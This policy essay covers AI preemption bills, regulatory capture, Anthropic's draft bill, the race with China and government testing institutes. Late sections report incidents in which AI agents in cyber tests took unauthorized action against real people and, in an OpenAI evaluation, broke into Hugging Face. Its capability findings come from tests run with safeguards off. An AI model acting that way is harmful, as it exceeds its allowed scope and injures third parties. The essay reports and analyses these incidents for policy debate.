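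Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor of state law into a federal ceiling. The three-year limit partly addresses this, since states would regain their powers unless Congress acted again. But Congress often extends temporary measures. In 1998 it barred states from taxing internet access for three years, extended the ban several times, and made it permanent in 2016. A federal law written for the models of 2026 could also be badly out of date by 2029, and states could not add to it in the meantime.

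Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft. The sponsors spent seven weeks revising it and introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They also narrowed the override of state law. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Carson's group, ARI, was only partly satisfied. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

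In September, three senators were negotiating a bill of their own. It would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes and let the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. The draft would also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

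Congress had passed none of these drafts by early December 2026, so the state laws stand for now. Congress could still lock in weak federal rules, but the drafts have become more reassuring since 2025. They first proposed overriding state laws for ten years with nothing in return, then for three years with substantial duties, and then proposed a narrower override.

### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture can take two forms. Large companies may support strict rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, or they may use their influence to weaken the rules. People who complain about capture in AI often have opposite fears, and a remedy for one form can make the other worse.

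Rules burden small companies more than their large rivals when compliance has a fixed cost. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, and half the revenue of a startup that takes in $10 million. If incumbents want rules for this reason, we would expect them to lobby for broad laws without exemptions and startups to oppose those laws. A law that exempts small firms, or one that the largest firms fight, is evidence against that motive.

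When companies weaken AI rules, they often do so through their expertise. They know more about their models than anyone in government, so legislators ask them for help with drafting, and regulators rely on their tests. Some of their advice will be good. Warning signs that the rules are being weakened are vague duties, high bars for government action, evaluators who depend on the companies for business, and federal laws that replace stronger state ones.

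SB 1047 does not look like an effort by large firms to shut out small ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did investors who spoke for startups, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Among the leading developers, only Anthropic offered even qualified support. It asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. One change largely removed the attorney general's power to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic's argument that this would keep the state from dictating untested safety practices was reasonable, but it also served the company's interests.

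Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, while OpenAI urged California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a later reply to a critic in which Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. If his own account is accurate, it counts against the idea that the company wanted only a token law, but it fits the idea that Anthropic wanted rivals to bear costs it had already accepted.

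### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

In October 2026, critics made both accusations about a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing to members of Congress, after Politico obtained a copy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. AI companies could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

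Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. The word "imminent" is a large part of the problem. As Anthropic's own biology tests showed, a developer can spend months unsure whether a model is dangerous, and a government that must prove imminent harm could do nothing during that time. Letting companies choose and pay their evaluators creates a milder version of the same problem, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee does not depend on the result.

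David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, criticized the draft from the other side. It would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, the threshold European legislators settled on in 2023. Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reported that the draft also contained a $500 million revenue test. That test would protect startups from any duty that included it, but duties based on computing power alone would reach more of them every year. Sacks is right on that narrower point, as are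 Dickinson and Frazier, and legislators could fix the problem by requiring both tests or by updating the computing threshold.

Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates criticized it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his own outline for legislation, with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to hold back dangerous models. The evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

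The outline is stricter than the October draft in ways that matter for regulatory capture. It would let the government block internal training and use, as well as public releases, if they posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", as determined through a defined administrative process. Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm even if they had complied with that law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agrees with him on both points, although Mowshowitz had doubted that the October draft was better than passing nothing.

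Sacks called the new plan regulatory capture. He wrote that the requirements were fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were building (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He preferred to rely on product liability to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei answered that companies should face both liability and regulation, since liability alone would not ensure safety.

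Sacks is right that the costs are fixed, but embedded evaluators and waiting periods would apply to frontier companies, not to businesses that adapt small models. His objection is strong only if the eventual definition of a frontier model is too broad. VandeHei and Allen noted another reply, that small models which anyone can download and alter also carry risks. This is a weaker defense of Amodei because, if legislators accept it, they have a reason to extend the rules to smaller developers, who would then bear the costs Sacks describes.

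Some supporters of regulation also distrust Amodei's motives. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought it foolish to say that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the people most worried about AI want much more than Amodei offered. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supported the audits, the evaluators and the blocking power, but wanted a longer waiting period and a pause in AI research while the United States sought a deal with China. He expected that officials would have to make contested judgments about which models to block, but still preferred that to trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own profits.

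A company's interest in a rule does not show that the rule is bad, so legislators have to judge each provision by what it does. The October draft is the clearest case in this record of a frontier company proposing terms that could have protected it from stronger regulation. Anthropic changed course after objections from outsiders, who had seen the draft only because someone leaked it.

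## Whether government involvement speeds up the race, and what waiting costs

People who worry about an AI race make two different claims about governments. Karnofsky feared that officials who took an interest in AI would try to win the race. Many opponents of regulation fear that rules at home will let a rival country, usually China, take the lead. If Karnofsky was right, people who want safer AI should hesitate before drawing official attention to it, whereas on the opponents' view that attention does harm only if it leads to rules.

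### Whether regulation hands the lead to China

In 2025 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that AI would keep advancing whatever rules the United States and other Western countries adopted. It concluded that regulation would do little for safety and that "the most likely result will be to place the US at a competitive disadvantage" to China. Cato doubted that any rule could stop people from downloading free open-source models. It also pointed to benefits that regulation might delay, such as self-driving cars and medical tools, and called the loss from strangling the technology incalculable. People who fear a catastrophe also call the harm they want to prevent incalculable, so Cato's claim doesn't settle whether regulation does more good than harm.

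*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) answered this kind of argument by asking whether deregulation would make any country more secure, leaving aside whether countries ought to cooperate. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thought it would do so only if leads in AI lasted, safety rules slowed companies down a great deal, and speed without safeguards made a country safer overall. He rejected all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. A country that races without safeguards helps its adversaries get dangerous tools, and may deploy systems that it cannot control.

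Abiri is most convincing on how quickly leads disappear. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download, with the best closed models. On cyber tasks, the two Chinese models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

But a short gap also supports Cato's argument. If Chinese developers are half a year behind, an American pause much longer than that would give up the lead, and dangerous capabilities would reach the public through open models anyway. Much therefore depends on how much time a rule takes. Publishing a safety framework, as California requires, takes a developer almost no time. The 60 to 90 day wait in Amodei's plan would use up roughly a quarter to three-quarters of a four to seven month lead if all progress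 stopped during the wait, which it would not.

Abiri has less evidence that regulation does little to hold companies back. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where a review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. An emissions standard doesn't require a carmaker to stop work while a rival catches up. He also assumes that a lead of a few months matters little, which may stop being true if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

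### What Washington did

The federal government was competing with China over AI before most safety advocates had influence with officials. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four months before Karnofsky's post, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the controls a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended limits to most of the world, but the Trump administration withdrew that extension in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

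Chip controls can appeal to people who hold either of Karnofsky's frames. A hawk wants to keep the rival behind, while someone who wants to slow down at home can do so more safely with a longer lead. If the controls work, they weaken Cato's objection, because a longer lead makes domestic rules less risky. Selling better chips to China shortens the lead and strengthens the objection.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 also mixed caution with competition. It told agencies to give researchers more computing power and to make it easier for AI specialists to immigrate, though Cato saw it as an early and sweeping move toward regulation. After Trump revoked it, official language shifted much further toward competition. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The following month, as Abiri recounts, OpenAI told the White House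 that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, promised to remove barriers to AI development, promote open-source models and speed up the construction of data centers and power plants. Cato liked those parts but objected to the plan's federal investments and worker training, and criticized it for not addressing how to attract skilled immigrants, so not everyone who opposes AI regulation wants the government to join the race. The plan also included some precautions, such as federal tests of frontier models for national security risks and more research on understanding and controlling AI systems.

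Federal support for AI development grew under both Biden and Trump. In January 2025, Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers. That July, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In November, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the national laboratories' data and supercomputers for AI for science. These steps went against Karnofsky's earlier advice that governments not step up research on making AI more capable.

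### Whether safety advocates caused it

The order of events suggests that much of this would have happened anyway. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the American chip controls came before public debate about AI risk grew rapidly. ChatGPT's commercial success, the strong model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and lobbying by AI companies later gave officials plenty of reasons to race that were unrelated to warnings of extinction.

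People worried about AI risk did have some part in the debate over chip export controls, and many of them would count the result as a success. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky was a leader, gave $55 million to start a research center at Georgetown University that went on to study the controls. The center's first director, Jason Matheny, worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. People with the same worries also helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the fastest in the race.

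No one can measure how much difference the advocates made. Safety advocates and hawks both told officials that AI would soon be enormously powerful, so an official could have believed the advocates' forecast, drawn the hawks' conclusion and never mentioned where the forecast came from. We also can't know what Washington would have done if the advocates had kept quiet. Britain's government was unusually receptive to safety advocates in 2023 and responded by building a testing institute. But Britain is a poor comparison because it has fewer frontier companies and less hope of winning a race, so it had less reason to join one.

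Karnofsky was right about which way governments leaned. He also worried that advocates would make things worse by raising AI's profile. That remains plausible, but the timing of the chip controls suggests that the race would have happened even if advocates had stayed quiet.

### What became of the low-regret suggestions

Most of Karnofsky's other suggestions on Cold Takes fared better, particularly in Britain. He wanted governments to hire people who understood the most serious risks and to build relationships with leading researchers. Britain set up its institute in 2023 and recruited from Google DeepMind and Oxford. Within about two years, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and the UK government (2025) described the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body. The institute has working agreements with several leading companies, although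 their cooperation is voluntary.

The Commerce Department set up a counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, soon afterward. The two bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In February 2025 the British government changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. Its new tasks were to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

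This was the redirection Karnofsky had feared, with an agency built for caution now framed around competition. But the agency could still do useful work. In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute published a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

That test also served Karnofsky's top concrete suggestion, to find out how advanced other countries' AI was. The joint test and the estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap provide the sort of facts he had in mind, and gathering them costs far less than a race. But they cover only models that Chinese companies have released. An official who suspects a secret program would need ordinary intelligence gathering, and the public has little way to judge whether governments have what they need from it.

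#### What testing capacity yields

The British institute's cyber tests best show what a government gets for its money. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier simulations, it had no weak path deliberately left for a model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

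OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test's network in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive wrote that he had expected the test to go unbeaten for much longer.

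AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so the tests measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Even so, a setup error alone can't easily explain how three successive models from the same company went from no successes to a perfect record on one test.

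Without the institute, the public would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of this. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the level at which its own policy calls for the strongest protections, and the institute said its results supported that rating. An outside test is more valuable when the company has a reason to want a particular answer, as Karnofsky found at Anthropic. But while the institute can warn people about a model, it cannot make a company delay the release. It published these findings on December 1, about two weeks after OpenAI released the model.

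Testing has also shown how quickly forecasts go out of date. The institute estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend as well. A law based on either estimate would have been wrong within months, which supports Karnofsky's preference for measuring before regulating. But progress this fast also means there may not be time to measure first.

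Even this low-regret step caused harm. During a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents under the institute's supervision took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened its security. The harm does not outweigh what the institute has learned from the tests, but a government that studies dangerous systems risks causing some harm itself.

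#### Research money and security

Public funding for alignment research has been useful but small. The US National Science Foundation awarded about $11 million for research on safe AI systems in 2023, through a program that Open Philanthropy helped fund. The British institute's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, and its £27 million pool included money from outside partners. Karnofsky envisioned agencies with far larger budgets, but nothing on that scale followed. There is little sign that anyone redirected these grants toward racing, although better control of AI systems also makes them easier to sell.

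He had also hoped that governments would help AI companies with information security, or even enforce it. They have done little of this. The British institute tests companies' safeguards and internal monitoring, and the American Action Plan proposed a center for sharing information about threats to AI systems. Neither comes close to the help that Anthropic said it would need to keep its model weights safe from state-backed hackers. People who see AI as a race between countries should worry about this gap as much as anyone, because if a rival can steal the weights, a country's lead lasts only until the theft.

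### What waiting costs

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not have covered the break-in, because it happened during OpenAI's own test.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit fits Dickinson and Frazier's preference for courts over new statutes, and the threat of damages may make other companies more careful. But the state sued four months after the break-in, and a court can still help only because the harm was limited. The incident is evidence that waiting does harm, though not that the harm is catastrophic.

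Waiting would do more harm if AI development sped up. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its team spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

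The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Even the lower figures matter to a government deciding whether to wait. California took a year to get from the veto of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53. If AI progresses at twice the old pace, it advances as much during a year of deliberation as it used to in two years. At 1.4 times the old pace, it advances as much as it used to in about 17 months. AI might speed up safety research too, but legislative sessions and laboratory studies with human volunteers still take as long as they did. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in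 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder. Economists' models of learning by waiting assume that people learn something about the risk each year. People learn less about the current technology if it has changed by the end of the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought the acceleration might compound. She reasoned that overall progress depends partly on computing power, which AI assistance had not increased, so better algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup in labor must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, she guessed that AI was making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive,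 close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported informally. A naive extension of the trend would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

This argument rests on rough assumptions about one company, and Cotra called the tenfold figure very uncertain. But if she is even partly right, a lead of a few months, or a delay of a few months for safety work, is worth much more than Abiri allows. Her argument strengthens the case for urgency in both of Karnofsky's frames.

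Many of the people building these systems want governments to prepare for that possibility. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signers at first (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown.

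The letter's signers asked for the ability to slow AI development, rather than for a slowdown itself. This is close to Karnofsky's advice to keep options open for future monitoring and regulation. In 2023 he thought governments could do that mainly by not committing themselves, but the signers argue that this particular option has to be built first. A government that waits for proof of danger before working out how to verify a pause may not have a method ready when the proof arrives.

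People who oppose new laws can reply that companies are already acting on their own. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October 2026, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI also said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security when it could not rule out that another model, then in development, had Critical cyber capability. These decisions, along with Anthropic's six-week delay, show that frontier companies will sometimes give up time or money for safety without a government order.

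These sacrifices are also small. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, only weeks after the date it had planned for the shelved model. The company chose the standard, ran the tests and could have decided otherwise. It was also already operating under an AI law, California's SB 53, which had been in force since January.

Anthropic's handling of its own threshold for AI-accelerated research is a reason to be cautious about relying on voluntary restraint. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said it had met the threshold only in November, and based that judgment on what it expected from future models. Voluntary restraint may be enough for a delay of a few weeks, but the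 letter's signatories, including the head of Anthropic, doubted it would be enough for a longer one.
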